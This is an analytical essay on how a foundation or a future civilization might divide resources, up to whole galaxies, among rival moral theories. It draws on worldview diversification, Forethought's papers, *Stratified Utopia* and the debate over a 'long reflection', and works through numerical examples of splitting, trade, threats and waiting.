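Separate budgets let a funder avoid saying how much it values success in one cause relative to another. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere objects to both this and the inconsistent exchange rates that fixed budgets produce. He suggests that the practice may be a crude approximation to maximizing expected value, in which case funders should improve their estimates, which are fairly advanced in global health but very rudimentary for the long-term future. He thinks this would cost less than $10 million, or about half a percent of what the foundation expects to give this year. He also finds the outlier principle inelegant and would replace it with relative values for different causes.

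The foundation did look for such values. By 2018 it had published an extensive report on which beings matter morally, but the report's author wasn't comfortable publishing even rough guesses about how much different animals matter. Better research might not have helped, because someone could know everything about a chicken's experience and still be unsure how much weight to give it.

Sempere's objection is stronger for the factual parts of a worldview. A foundation can estimate how many hens a campaign will free from cages, or how likely an engineered pandemic is, without a new theory of value. A worldview combines such questions with moral ones, so a foundation that treats whole worldviews as incomparable may mistake uncertainty about facts for the lack of a common scale. It could use the same factual estimates for all its buckets and split its money only over the moral disagreements that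 remain.

The foundation's choices imply comparisons between causes, whether or not it makes them explicitly. At its current threshold, another $100 for global health would save about a year of healthy life, so whenever the foundation spends $100 on AI safety instead, it acts as if that grant were worth at least as much. Before it lowered the threshold, the same $100 would have saved two years.

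## Do a foundation's reasons hold for a whole civilization?

Several of a foundation's reasons for splitting its money among moral theories depend on facts about philanthropy, so they may not apply to a civilization dividing galaxies among those theories.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy thought it could transform several causes at once, and that focusing on one would bring rapidly diminishing returns. A funder runs out of good grants because each cause has only so many capable organizations and solvable problems. A civilization dividing up galaxies doesn't face that limit. On total utilitarianism, the billionth galaxy adds as much value as the first, because whatever arrangement of matter produces the most well-being in one galaxy would produce just as much in any other. On a satiable theory, returns may diminish much faster than they do in philanthropy. For example, someone who mainly wants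 people to live well on Earth gains almost nothing from a second galaxy. How fast returns diminish therefore depends on the moral theory rather than on the supply of good projects.

A foundation's practical reasons for splitting mostly don't apply to a civilization. Unlike Coefficient Giving, a civilization that can settle galaxies presumably has no trouble building up staff, and it would learn little about leaving one galaxy wild by filling another with happy lives. It may still want to be able to change its mind, but that is a reason to leave some galaxies unallocated rather than to divide them by credence.

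The lack of a common scale is still a problem for a civilization, because having more resources doesn't make theories easier to compare if they disagree about, in Coefficient Giving's words, "what kind of thing matters at all". But this problem never favoured splitting over backing one theory.

Finally, a foundation can leave some causes to other donors. A civilization that controls everything can't, although it may control less than it thinks.

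### How much does a theory need?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how close an ordinary good future would come to the best one. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. They call a future above 0.5 "mostly great" and one above 0.9 a "eutopia".

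Their test case is a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives in our solar system, with very little suffering. Many people would expect this to count as mostly great. Whether it does depends on how value grows with resources.

On a linear theory, value has no upper limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value, and the common-sense utopia would achieve far less. If a civilization splits its resources equally among three linear theories whose preferred uses for them don't overlap, each theory gets at most a third of its possible value, so the future can't be mostly great, whichever theory is true. Backing one theory chosen by a fair lottery has the same expected value on each theory, but it leaves a one-in-three chance of the best future.

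Using every galaxy isn't enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best use of matter is probably many times as valuable as almost any other, just as a few creative works are far more popular than the rest. Some of their evidence is thin. In one survey they cite, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but that is weak evidence about minds nobody has built yet. They add that even someone unsure whether value is so unequally spread should expect the best uses to be far more valuable than the others, because the chance of extremely valuable uses dominates the average. If so, good compromises between linear theories are rare, and the sparsely settled galaxy worth 0.8 on both A and B, which made trade attractive in earlier examples, would be an exception.

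Other theories put an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, it may have little effect on the civilization's choices. The universe is probably far larger than the part humans can reach, and it may contain many other civilizations. Whatever humans do would then add only a little to a very large total, and a flattening curve is almost straight over such a small stretch. Under such a theory, even a civilization that controls every galaxy it can reach is like one donor among many, and it should treat the theory as linear for practical purposes.

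To be satiable, a theory therefore has to limit the value of the difference humanity makes. It also needs a rule for combining goods and bads. One method applies the limit to goods and bads separately and then subtracts, while the other subtracts first and applies the limit to the result. Let *G* be the number of star systems that are common-sense utopias and *D* the number that are as bad as a utopia is good, and let f(x) = x/(x + 1), which is ½ when x is 1 and approaches 1 as x grows. The first method gives f(G) − f(D), and the second gives f(G − D) when G is greater than D.

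| Future | Counted separately | Counted together |
|---|---|---|
| One utopia | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five utopias | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Ten utopias and one bad star system | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Every reachable star a utopia except one bad one | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A million galaxies of utopias, a million bad galaxies and one more utopia | 0.00 | 0.50 |

If goods and bads count separately, a single bad star system cancels half the value of an otherwise perfect universe. Such a theory needs few resources but is almost impossible to satisfy while anything goes badly elsewhere. If they count together, the theory is easy to satisfy, but the last row is hard to believe, because one extra utopia raises two million galaxies from worthless to the threshold of mostly great.

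Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. But they consider only views that can compare every pair of prospects, and ordinary values may not do that. Someone who cares about her family, her city and the Earth may have no opinion about the balance of goods and bads in distant galaxies. She could be easy to satisfy, although her values don't fit in the table.

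### When the civilization doesn't know which view is right

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider someone who divides her credence equally among three utilitarian views, which differ in whether value has limits.

| Future | No limits | Limits above and below | Limit above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
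| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

She has two options. The safe option has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia, which I take to be the worst future.

If she averages the columns, the safe option is worth 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this rule gives absurd results when people learn about the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this rule, in choices whose effects stayed the same size, the discovery would have cut the weight of the unlimited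 view to less than a billionth of what it had been.

Another method scales the views by what they have in common. The first and third views treat bads in the same way, so the worst future should be equally bad on both, which requires multiplying the first column by 10,000. The second and third views have the same upper limit, so their columns can stay as they are. The safe option is now worth about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667, which reverses the choice. Variance normalization puts the safe option slightly ahead.

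Moorhouse and MacAskill don't insist on any of these methods, but they think the more plausible ones give the unlimited view the most influence over choices between futures better than extinction. A maximizer would then tend to favor that view over satiable theories, even though very little would be enough to satisfy them.

### Dividing by kind

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a deal that looks generous to everyone. Suppose most people have common-sense values and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets every other reachable galaxy, the majority has nearly everything it wants, while the minority loses one galaxy in 20 billion.

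A single civilization with 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in a common-sense theory could divide its resources in the same way. Splitting in proportion to credence would instead devote 8 billion galaxies to the common-sense theory, all but one of which would add almost nothing according to that theory. The civilization would give up 40% of the value possible under total utilitarianism for this tiny gain.

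Bargaining might not correct the waste if all galaxies were alike. In the earlier example with a satiable theory B, the first ten galaxies were worth 95 points and forty were worth 97. With a 40% share, B's representative would lose two points by giving up thirty galaxies, and A's representative could offer her nothing in return. The Milky Way makes a deal possible because it matters especially to one side. If each theory received its share at random, the common-sense representative would have only a 40% chance of getting the Milky Way, so she would trade 8 billion random galaxies for it.

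The foundation's "outlier opportunities" principle, which favours accepting an ordinary loss by one worldview's standards for an exceptional gain by another's, also supports the deal. Giving up one galaxy in 20 billion to achieve nearly everything on a common-sense theory is a very clear example of such a trade. The principle may be the part of the foundation's thinking that applies best to a civilization.

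An online essay from 2025, *Stratified Utopia*, gives a numerical version. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and spending time with friends, from "exotic" ones, such as maximizing total well-being. Mundane values mostly concern what is near us in space and time, while exotic values apply equally everywhere. Let *x* be the share of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and *y* the share of distant resources that does. The essay gives the two sets of values these scores:

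mundane: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic: x + 100y.

| Division | Mundane score | Exotic score |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of everything | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Exotic values get 60% of everything | 40.4 | 60.6 |
| Exotic values get everything | 0 | 101 |
| Mundane values get what is near, exotic values what is distant | 100 | 100 |
| The reverse | 1 | 1 |

Sorting the resources nearly doubles both scores compared with an equal split. It also beats giving each side a share of every resource in proportion to its credence, on both scores, if credence in exotic values is between about 1% and 99%. Neither comparison requires an exchange rate between the two scales. At 51% credence in exotic values, My Favourite Theory would give them everything, which gains one point on their scale and loses all 100 on the other.

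Both formulas are linear, so the gain comes from differences between the resources, as it did with the dense and ordinary galaxies. If all the resources were alike, a maximizer facing two linear theories would put everything behind one of them. Here they differ, so with 60% credence in exotic values she also assigns near and far resources to different theories, unless a point on the exotic scale counts for more than about 67 points on the mundane one.

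That limit could easily be exceeded in practice. Suppose an ordinary happy star system is worth 1 on both common-sense morality and total utilitarianism, but the best utilitarian use of a star system is worth 1,000 on total utilitarianism and nothing on common-sense morality. A maximizer would then convert even our solar system to the utilitarian use if her credence in total utilitarianism were above 0.1%. A common-sense theory can need very few resources to be satisfied and still get nothing from a maximizer, because total utilitarianism values the utilitarian use of each star system so highly. Bargaining protects the common-sense theory better, since its representative has a share to trade with.

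How the values are sorted also matters. *Stratified Utopia* considers dividing the future by time instead of distance, with mundane values controlling everything for the first million years and exotic values afterwards. Even people who care mostly about the near future may not want their descendants, or places like Jerusalem and Mecca, to disappear when the million years run out, and dividing by distance avoids this problem.

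### How likely is a sorted future?

The author of *Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of such a future at about 5%, by multiplying rough estimates for four conditions.

| Condition | Estimate | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that gain most from them | 75% | Humanity goes extinct first |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence | 50% | One group, or misaligned AI, takes control |
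| The two kinds of values still favour different resources | 45% | People start to collect galaxies for status |
| The division lasts | 30% | Later generations break the agreement |

The author calls this multiplication naive. It is correct only if each estimate was made assuming that the earlier conditions hold. If the estimates were made independently and the conditions tend to occur together, the true figure would be higher. A critic complained online that the author had started from an attractive future and then looked for arguments that it would happen, and that a war over values would probably end with one side taking everything. The author accepted the first point and gave a range of 5–10%. None of this matters much to whether a civilization that could sort its resources should do so.

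The low figure for durability seems reasonable. Tomasik notes that a message would take about 55 million years to travel from the edge of our supercluster to its centre, and a reply would take just as long. Groups in different galaxies would struggle to check that the others were keeping their promises. He suggests each galaxy might contain a balance of factions, so that they could watch one another. But giving every faction a share of everything sacrifices the gains from sorting. Dividing by kind is most valuable when the parties care about different places, but that is also when they are least able to supervise each other.

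Alien civilizations could leave humanity with fewer resources to divide. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by Robin Hanson and colleagues in which the expansion of these civilizations would leave humanity with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and raises the concern that this might be too few to satisfy mundane values. That seems unlikely if one galaxy is enough, since the Milky Way would be at most a hundred-thousandth of the total.

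### Two linear theories and the same galaxies

Sorting achieves nothing in the original example because the hundred galaxies are identical and both A and B are linear. The only question is how many galaxies go to each use. Tomasik gives a similar case where one faction wants to make as many paperclips as possible and another wants to make as many staples as possible. If the first faction has twice as much power, it could take two-thirds of the resources, or the two could fight, with the first having a two-thirds chance of winning. If fighting destroys nothing, neither faction would prefer the split to the fight.

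Whether compromise beats a winner-takes-all contest depends on how value grows with resources. The table compares a guaranteed 60–40 split with a lottery in which A has a 60% chance of getting all the resources and B has a 40% chance. Having all the resources is worth 100 on each theory.

| Value grows with | Certain division: value on A, value on B | Lottery: expected value on A, on B |
|---|---|---|
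| The square root of resources | 77, 63 | 60, 40 |
| Resources | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| The square of resources | 36, 16 | 60, 40 |

The division is better on both theories if returns diminish, and worse on both if returns increase. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, and who would therefore rather gamble on one enormous brain than accept half the matter for certain. He thinks such views are rare, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find them very implausible. But a civilization that took two of them seriously would have a clear reason not to split its resources.

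Linear theories can still gain from trade if they value different materials. Tomasik imagines that the paperclip makers need planets rich in iron and carbon, while a rival faction needs stars to power simulations of happy lives. A single object can also serve two theories. If the staple makers can fit paperclips inside their staples, they can offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources. Forethought calls such things "hybrid goods" and gives the example of a society whose members are both blissful and wise, which would suit people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom.

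Forethought nevertheless doubts that most linear views would gain much from trade, because each view's best use of resources is likely to be very specific. Similar views may even be the hardest to reconcile. For example, two people who value the worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

The distant galaxies may also attract more claimants than the deal over the Milky Way suggests. A selfish person can have linear preferences too, if she wants ever more copies of herself, shrines to her image, or galaxies to collect. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists will be ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would still be only one in a hundred of those with linear preferences, so the utilitarians would have to share the distant galaxies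 with many other people who always want more. Wealth may also make satiable people less satiable, because once someone has everything she needs, what she still wants may be something she can never have enough of.

### Objections to what happens in someone else's share

The discussion so far has assumed that each theory values only what happens with its own share. But Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that, from some environmentalist and suffering-focused perspectives, widespread settlement of space might be a catastrophe however people divided it. The only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature preserve. Someone with such a view gains little from controlling a galaxy, because she cares about what happens in all the others.

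Her share can still be useful for trade. Tomasik compares suffering to pollution. Suppose a faction wants to run computer programs that suffer, because they use slightly fewer resources than programs that don't. People who oppose suffering could give the faction some of their stars in exchange for running the other kind.

For example, suppose theory B is instead a suffering-focused theory on which an empty galaxy is worth 0 and each galaxy filled in A's usual way is worth −1, because the lives in it include some suffering. Suppose also that A's supporters could remove nine-tenths of the suffering by giving up 5% of the value they see in each galaxy.

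| Arrangement | Value on A | Value on the suffering-focused theory |
|---|---|---|
| 60 galaxies filled as usual, 40 left empty | 60 | −60 |
| 100 galaxies filled with less suffering | 95 | −10 |

The second arrangement is far better on both theories, even though the suffering-focused theory no longer has any galaxies of its own. Here the parties do best by changing how they use the galaxies. Proportional splitting would not achieve this, because it lets each party use its own share as it likes.

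No such deal is available if one theory condemns what another values. The critic of *Stratified Utopia* imagines one person who considers the natural world a pit of suffering and another who considers life in an environment managed by AI a kind of torture. The author replied that people who care so much about suffering usually care about it wherever it occurs, so distant galaxies should matter far more to them than the Earth. This reply helps with the dispute over nearby nature, but it puts the people who care about suffering in conflict with everyone who wants to settle those galaxies. The author also conceded that some disputes about nearby places would remain. For example, some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt on the Temple Mount, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

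Threats also become possible when people object to what others do. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. Even rare threats could be disastrous if people carry them out. If a galaxy of torment is a hundred times as bad as a happy galaxy is good, it outweighs ninety-nine happy galaxies.

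The table gives Forethought's view of whether trade between groups would lead to a mostly great future, depending on which kind of theory is true.

| Kind of theory | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, goods and bads counted together, similar weights | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, counted together, bads weigh much more | Unlikely | More likely |
| Upper limit, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely | More likely |
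| Linear, similar weights | Uncertain, and unlikely without hybrid goods | Unlikely without hybrid goods |
| Linear, bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Unlikely without hybrid goods |

The third row seems to overstate how well a world without threats would go. If one bad star system is enough to cancel half the value of a perfect universe, then a single group that runs painful programs because they use few resources could do as much damage as a threat. Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that means sacrificing other things, and should give a small share of resources to views that are easily satisfied. It admits that it hasn't studied threats in much depth. There is little public research on threats because people worry that spreading it could make them more common.

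A civilization that divides its galaxies only because of its own moral doubts has less to fear from threats. Moral theories can't make threats, and the civilization can refuse to win concessions for one of them by creating torment. The danger arises when it hands the shares to people or AI systems that can act independently. This is more a reason to restrict what they may do with their shares than to give everything to one theory.

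Restrictions are also risky because, as Forethought points out, a majority might ban something that it doesn't want but that a minority values enormously. If most people find filling a galaxy with simple, blissful minds repugnant, they could forbid it everywhere. A utilitarian with 20 billion galaxies might then be unable to use any of them for what she considers best.

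## Should the division be fixed now or left until more is known?

A civilization with 60% credence in A could leave its galaxies alone for a while and try to find out which theory is true. Waiting makes sense only if what it learns might change the allocation and it doesn't lose too much in the meantime.

Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected benefit of learning something before making a choice. In his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) suggests that taking moral doubt seriously has important implications for the value of research into moral philosophy. Someone certain of A has no reason to fund such research, but someone with 60% credence in A might redirect every galaxy because of what it finds.

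### When waiting pays

Suppose that using all 100 galaxies as the true theory recommends is worth 1, whichever theory that is. Backing A now then has an expected value of 0.6. If the civilization waits, it has a 50% chance of learning the truth. Otherwise it learns nothing and backs A anyway. Waiting costs it a fraction *d* of the galaxies, perhaps because someone else takes them. The expected value of waiting is

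(1 − d) × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8 × (1 − d),

which is more than 0.6 as long as *d* is below 25%.

Evidence can also mislead. Suppose some of the civilization's discoveries are wrong, errors are equally likely whichever theory is true, and the civilization trusts every discovery. The table shows the largest loss worth accepting in order to wait.

| Chance of reaching a verdict | No verdicts are wrong | One in five is wrong | Two in five are wrong |
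|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| 25% | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| 100% | 40% | 25% | 0% |

If more than two in five verdicts were wrong, waiting would do harm even if the delay had no other downside. The harm would come from trusting the verdicts, since a civilization that knew how unreliable they were could ignore them and back A.

With A and B, waiting means following B in the meantime, because the galaxies stay wild. Suppose the only drawback of waiting is lost time, and *d* is the fraction of the galaxies' useful life that passes during the wait. If A is true, the civilization gets 1 − *d*. If B is true, it gets 1 if it finds this out, and *d* if it doesn't and then fills the galaxies. The expected value of waiting is then 0.8 − 0.4*d*, so the civilization should wait unless *d* is more than half.

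### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord have proposed a "long reflection", in which a world safe from catastrophe would debate what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes an Oxford research centre's suggestion that this might take tens of thousands of years. The proposed lengths collected in Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) range from centuries (Ord) to perhaps a million years (MacAskill).

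Such delays may do little harm in themselves. In a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post by Wei Dai, Ord says that he would ideally take thousands of years, and that the upper limit is millions of years, after which humanity would start to lose an appreciable fraction of the future. In the model, *d* therefore depends mostly on what people do while they wait. If waiting adds a 0.03% chance each year that a war or a seizure of power ruins everything, the chance over a thousand years is about 26%, more than the 25% that the first calculation allows.

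Hanson thinks people would get so used to a static world that many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto ending it, and the reflection might last forever. An endless reflection would leave the galaxies wild, so supporters of B would have a good reason to use their veto.

Ord replies that he and MacAskill never proposed banning all new technology until the reflection ended. They would delay only radical steps, such as spreading through the galaxy or building superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans). This answers the complaint about a static world better than the one about the veto, since they would still delay settling space.

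*Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports another objection, made by Stocker and Hanson, that reducing the risk of catastrophe involves some of the decisions the reflection was supposed to postpone. For example, a government strong enough to stop anyone from settling space would already have answered many questions about who should hold power.

Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues that lack of time is not people's only problem. They are also bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, they care a great deal about status, and flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. If he is right, people would reach many wrong verdicts and trust them, as in the right-hand columns of the table. His main hope is that humanity, which has somehow made moral progress over very long periods, might continue to do so if nobody gains the power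 to derail it permanently.

Ord agrees with much of this and sees self-correction as part of the long reflection. But he would deal with the most urgent dangers before reflecting, whereas Dai thinks the world can't be secure until the correction is mostly complete, because overconfident people might end it too early. Ord expects any traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That seems optimistic about traps that work by making people more confident.

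### Would people reach the same answer?

The model also assumes that careful inquiry can lead to the truth. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and act on it, and concludes that they probably wouldn't.

People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying preferences matters can both support a new hospital. With much better technology, the first might want to create minds in undifferentiated bliss that have hardly any preferences to satisfy. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

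Moral progress so far is also weak evidence of future convergence. People naturally approve of the values that led to their own, and might have approved of different ones if another country had industrialised first. Much past progress also happened because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that sincerely enjoy their servitude and so wouldn't object.

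Advanced AI could correct factual mistakes and let each person simulate millions of years of reflection. But people might choose AI advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do with human advisers, or might not want to reflect at all. Greater wealth might not make them more altruistic either. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

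More generally, Forethought argues that people may not come to share the same moral views, whether or not there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, they may seem so alien that people avoid learning them, or learn them without changing how they act. If there aren't, people have little reason to reach the same views. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently, which Forethought likens to picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

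The first half of the dilemma makes people less likely to act on the truth, but not necessarily less likely to find it. The second half is a bigger problem for the model, because it leaves no shared truth to learn. Waiting could still help each person discover what she would value after reflection, but those values might differ from person to person.

MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* persuaded him to raise this to nearly 10%. After further analysis, his best guess became 5–10%, which he gives in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* His optimism comes mainly from the possibility that a minority will find the right view and trade with everyone else. He warns that this optimism leaves aside the risk of futures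 with enormous amounts of suffering.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill says he is very unsure how much people's views would converge. Large groups might end up agreeing, or all eight billion people might have quite different views. *Convergence and Compromise* describes both possibilities as more likely than a middle case in which humans agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. The model's 50% chance could therefore mean that inquiry is equally likely to work well or hardly at all. If so, a civilization could wait, see whether the views of people who reflected independently were converging, and stop waiting if they weren't.

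### Theories can wait more easily than people

If the civilization would otherwise split its 100 galaxies 60–40 between theories A and B, it can justify waiting without comparing stakes across theories. Waiting gives an even chance of learning which theory is true and using all the galaxies well, and otherwise leads to the same split. If A is true, splitting now is worth 60 on A and waiting is worth 80, before any losses from the delay. If B is true, the values on B are 40 and 70. Waiting is therefore better on both theories if it loses less than a quarter of the galaxies. This wouldn't hold if the civilization planned to back A alone, because if A is true, that plan already uses every galaxy well and waiting couldn't improve on it.

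Weaker evidence is worth much less to someone who splits. Suppose she finds two theories equally probable, and an argument will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. Waiting for the argument raises the value she expects on each theory only from 50 points to 52, so she shouldn't wait if she would lose more than about 4% of her galaxies by doing so.

A person's values may not depend on which theory is true. Suppose an owner wants wild galaxies because she loves wilderness, and would still want them if someone proved A to her. She can have 40 wild galaxies now, or agree to an inquiry with a 40% chance of leaving all 100 wild and a 60% chance of filling them all. If each wild galaxy matters as much to her as the last, she is indifferent between the two. If their value to her grows with the square root of their number, the inquiry is worth only as much to her as 16 guaranteed galaxies, so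 she would prefer any guaranteed share above 16.

An owner who wants wild galaxies only because she believes B is true should be happier to wait, since she expects a good inquiry to prove her right. But if she suspects that the inquiry will favor the most persuasive side, she has the same reason to take her share now.

Forethought suspects that many people would refuse to follow the conclusions they would reach after more reflection. Someone buying a birthday present for her partner might believe that, after years of ethical reflection, she could no longer justify giving her partner's interests special importance. She would probably still buy the present. Postponing the division so that everyone can reflect offers little to people like her, and they risk losing what they already have.

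### Deals while nobody knows who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers deals that people can make only before they know the outcome. In one example, the United States and China agree to fixed shares of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise gain a decisive advantage through AI.

A calculation shows why the opportunity might disappear. Suppose that without a deal, one of two countries will win all 100 galaxies, and that for both, value grows with the square root of resources. The table shows which splits both countries would prefer to that gamble, given as the first country's share.

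| First country's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Most the second would let it have |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 70% | 49 | 91 |
| 90% | 81 | 99 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

An even split is possible only in the first two rows, and once the winner is known for certain, it has no selfish reason to share. This case for early agreement depends on diminishing returns or a dislike of risk, as does the foundation's argument from a veil of ignorance.

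*Convergence and Compromise* suggests that people may be harder to satisfy once they are very rich, so bargaining early might also leave more of them content.

Some early decisions could be permanent even if no one makes a deal. *How to make the future better*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that resources in space could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth. Whoever took them first might outgrow everyone else without fighting. The essay suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement and restricting resource grabs through treaties or decisions by leading countries. Keeping the division open may require an early agreement too, because a country can't safely wait if its rivals don't.

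### The danger of fixing mistakes

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* supports at least some early deals, because people who don't yet know who will be powerful tend to agree on terms that benefit everyone. But it warns that people might commit themselves before they are wise enough, and then be unable to rebuild lost wealth by working. It therefore recommends requiring people to show that they understand a deal, limiting the fraction of future resources they can stake, and cancelling deals that were clearly misconceived when made. With a 10% limit, for example, someone who made a disastrous deal would still keep 90% of her future resources.

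How much harm a fixed division could do depends on what it fixes. If a treaty reserves 60 galaxies for happy lives and everyone later becomes convinced of B, those galaxies are wasted according to the only theory anyone believes. If the treaty instead gives the 60 galaxies to the people who now support A, those people can leave the galaxies wild if they change their minds. They could also switch to a theory nobody has thought of yet, which would get nothing under the first treaty. Fixing people's shares is much less dangerous than fixing how they may use them, although it could still leave nothing for people who don't exist yet.

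A commenter on Dai's post suggests using the values of people in 2026 as a safeguard against anyone later reshaping the world in ways that almost everyone today would hate. The commenter concedes that earlier civilizations with the same rule might have locked in the duty of wives to obey their husbands.

### Partial commitments

The civilization could allocate some galaxies now and keep the rest in reserve. But if both theories are linear and each galaxy loses the same fraction of its value by waiting, a reason to wait with one galaxy is a reason to wait with every galaxy, so this choice is also all or nothing. A reserve makes more sense if B is satiable and the first ten wild galaxies provide 95 of its 100 points. The civilization could then permanently protect those ten and decide about the other ninety later. This would keep most of what matters on B safe from a later mistake, and would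 give up only ten galaxies if A is true.

Shares could also expire, with each theory controlling its galaxies for, say, a million years before the civilization divides them again. This works badly when one use is harder to reverse than the other. The civilization can fill a wild galaxy with people later, but once it has, it can't simply remove them, and it may be unable to restore the wilderness. It should therefore require stronger evidence to fill a galaxy than to leave one wild for another term.

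A third option is to let shares follow the civilization's credences as they change. This corrects mistakes gradually. But when the civilization expects its credences to shift, re-splitting can be worse according to both theories than a plan made in advance. It also rewards persuasion, so supporters of A and B might spend their resources on propaganda, which would make the evidence less reliable even though more would depend on it.

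A deadline would limit how long a small group could prolong the reflection. For example, if the civilization couldn't agree within ten thousand years, the galaxies would be split 60–40 by default. But anyone who preferred that split to the likely result of the reflection would have a reason to stall.

MacAskill's more recent writing focuses less on choosing shares and more on choosing a process. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) introduces his word for a society that is on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will keep her options open. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe might be very low, many futures might still be possible, and better arguments might tend to win debates. The long reflection is one possible version of viatopia.

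In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill leaves open whether a viatopia should make its biggest decisions early or postpone them as long as possible. He likes the interviewer's comparison with a constitutional convention. The framers of the US constitution fixed procedures that allowed debate and later change, rather than giving one family absolute power. But procedures aren't neutral. A rule that requires 70% support before anyone fills a galaxy would favour B, and a rule that lets each owner decide would favour whoever acts first.

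*Why viatopia is important*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who would reject a full programme of reflection might still accept an intermediate goal like this. It describes a global convention that repeatedly extends its own term as its members find more questions to consider. People who would never agree at the outset to wait ten thousand years might support such a convention, but each extension would give them another chance to break the agreement and start taking galaxies.
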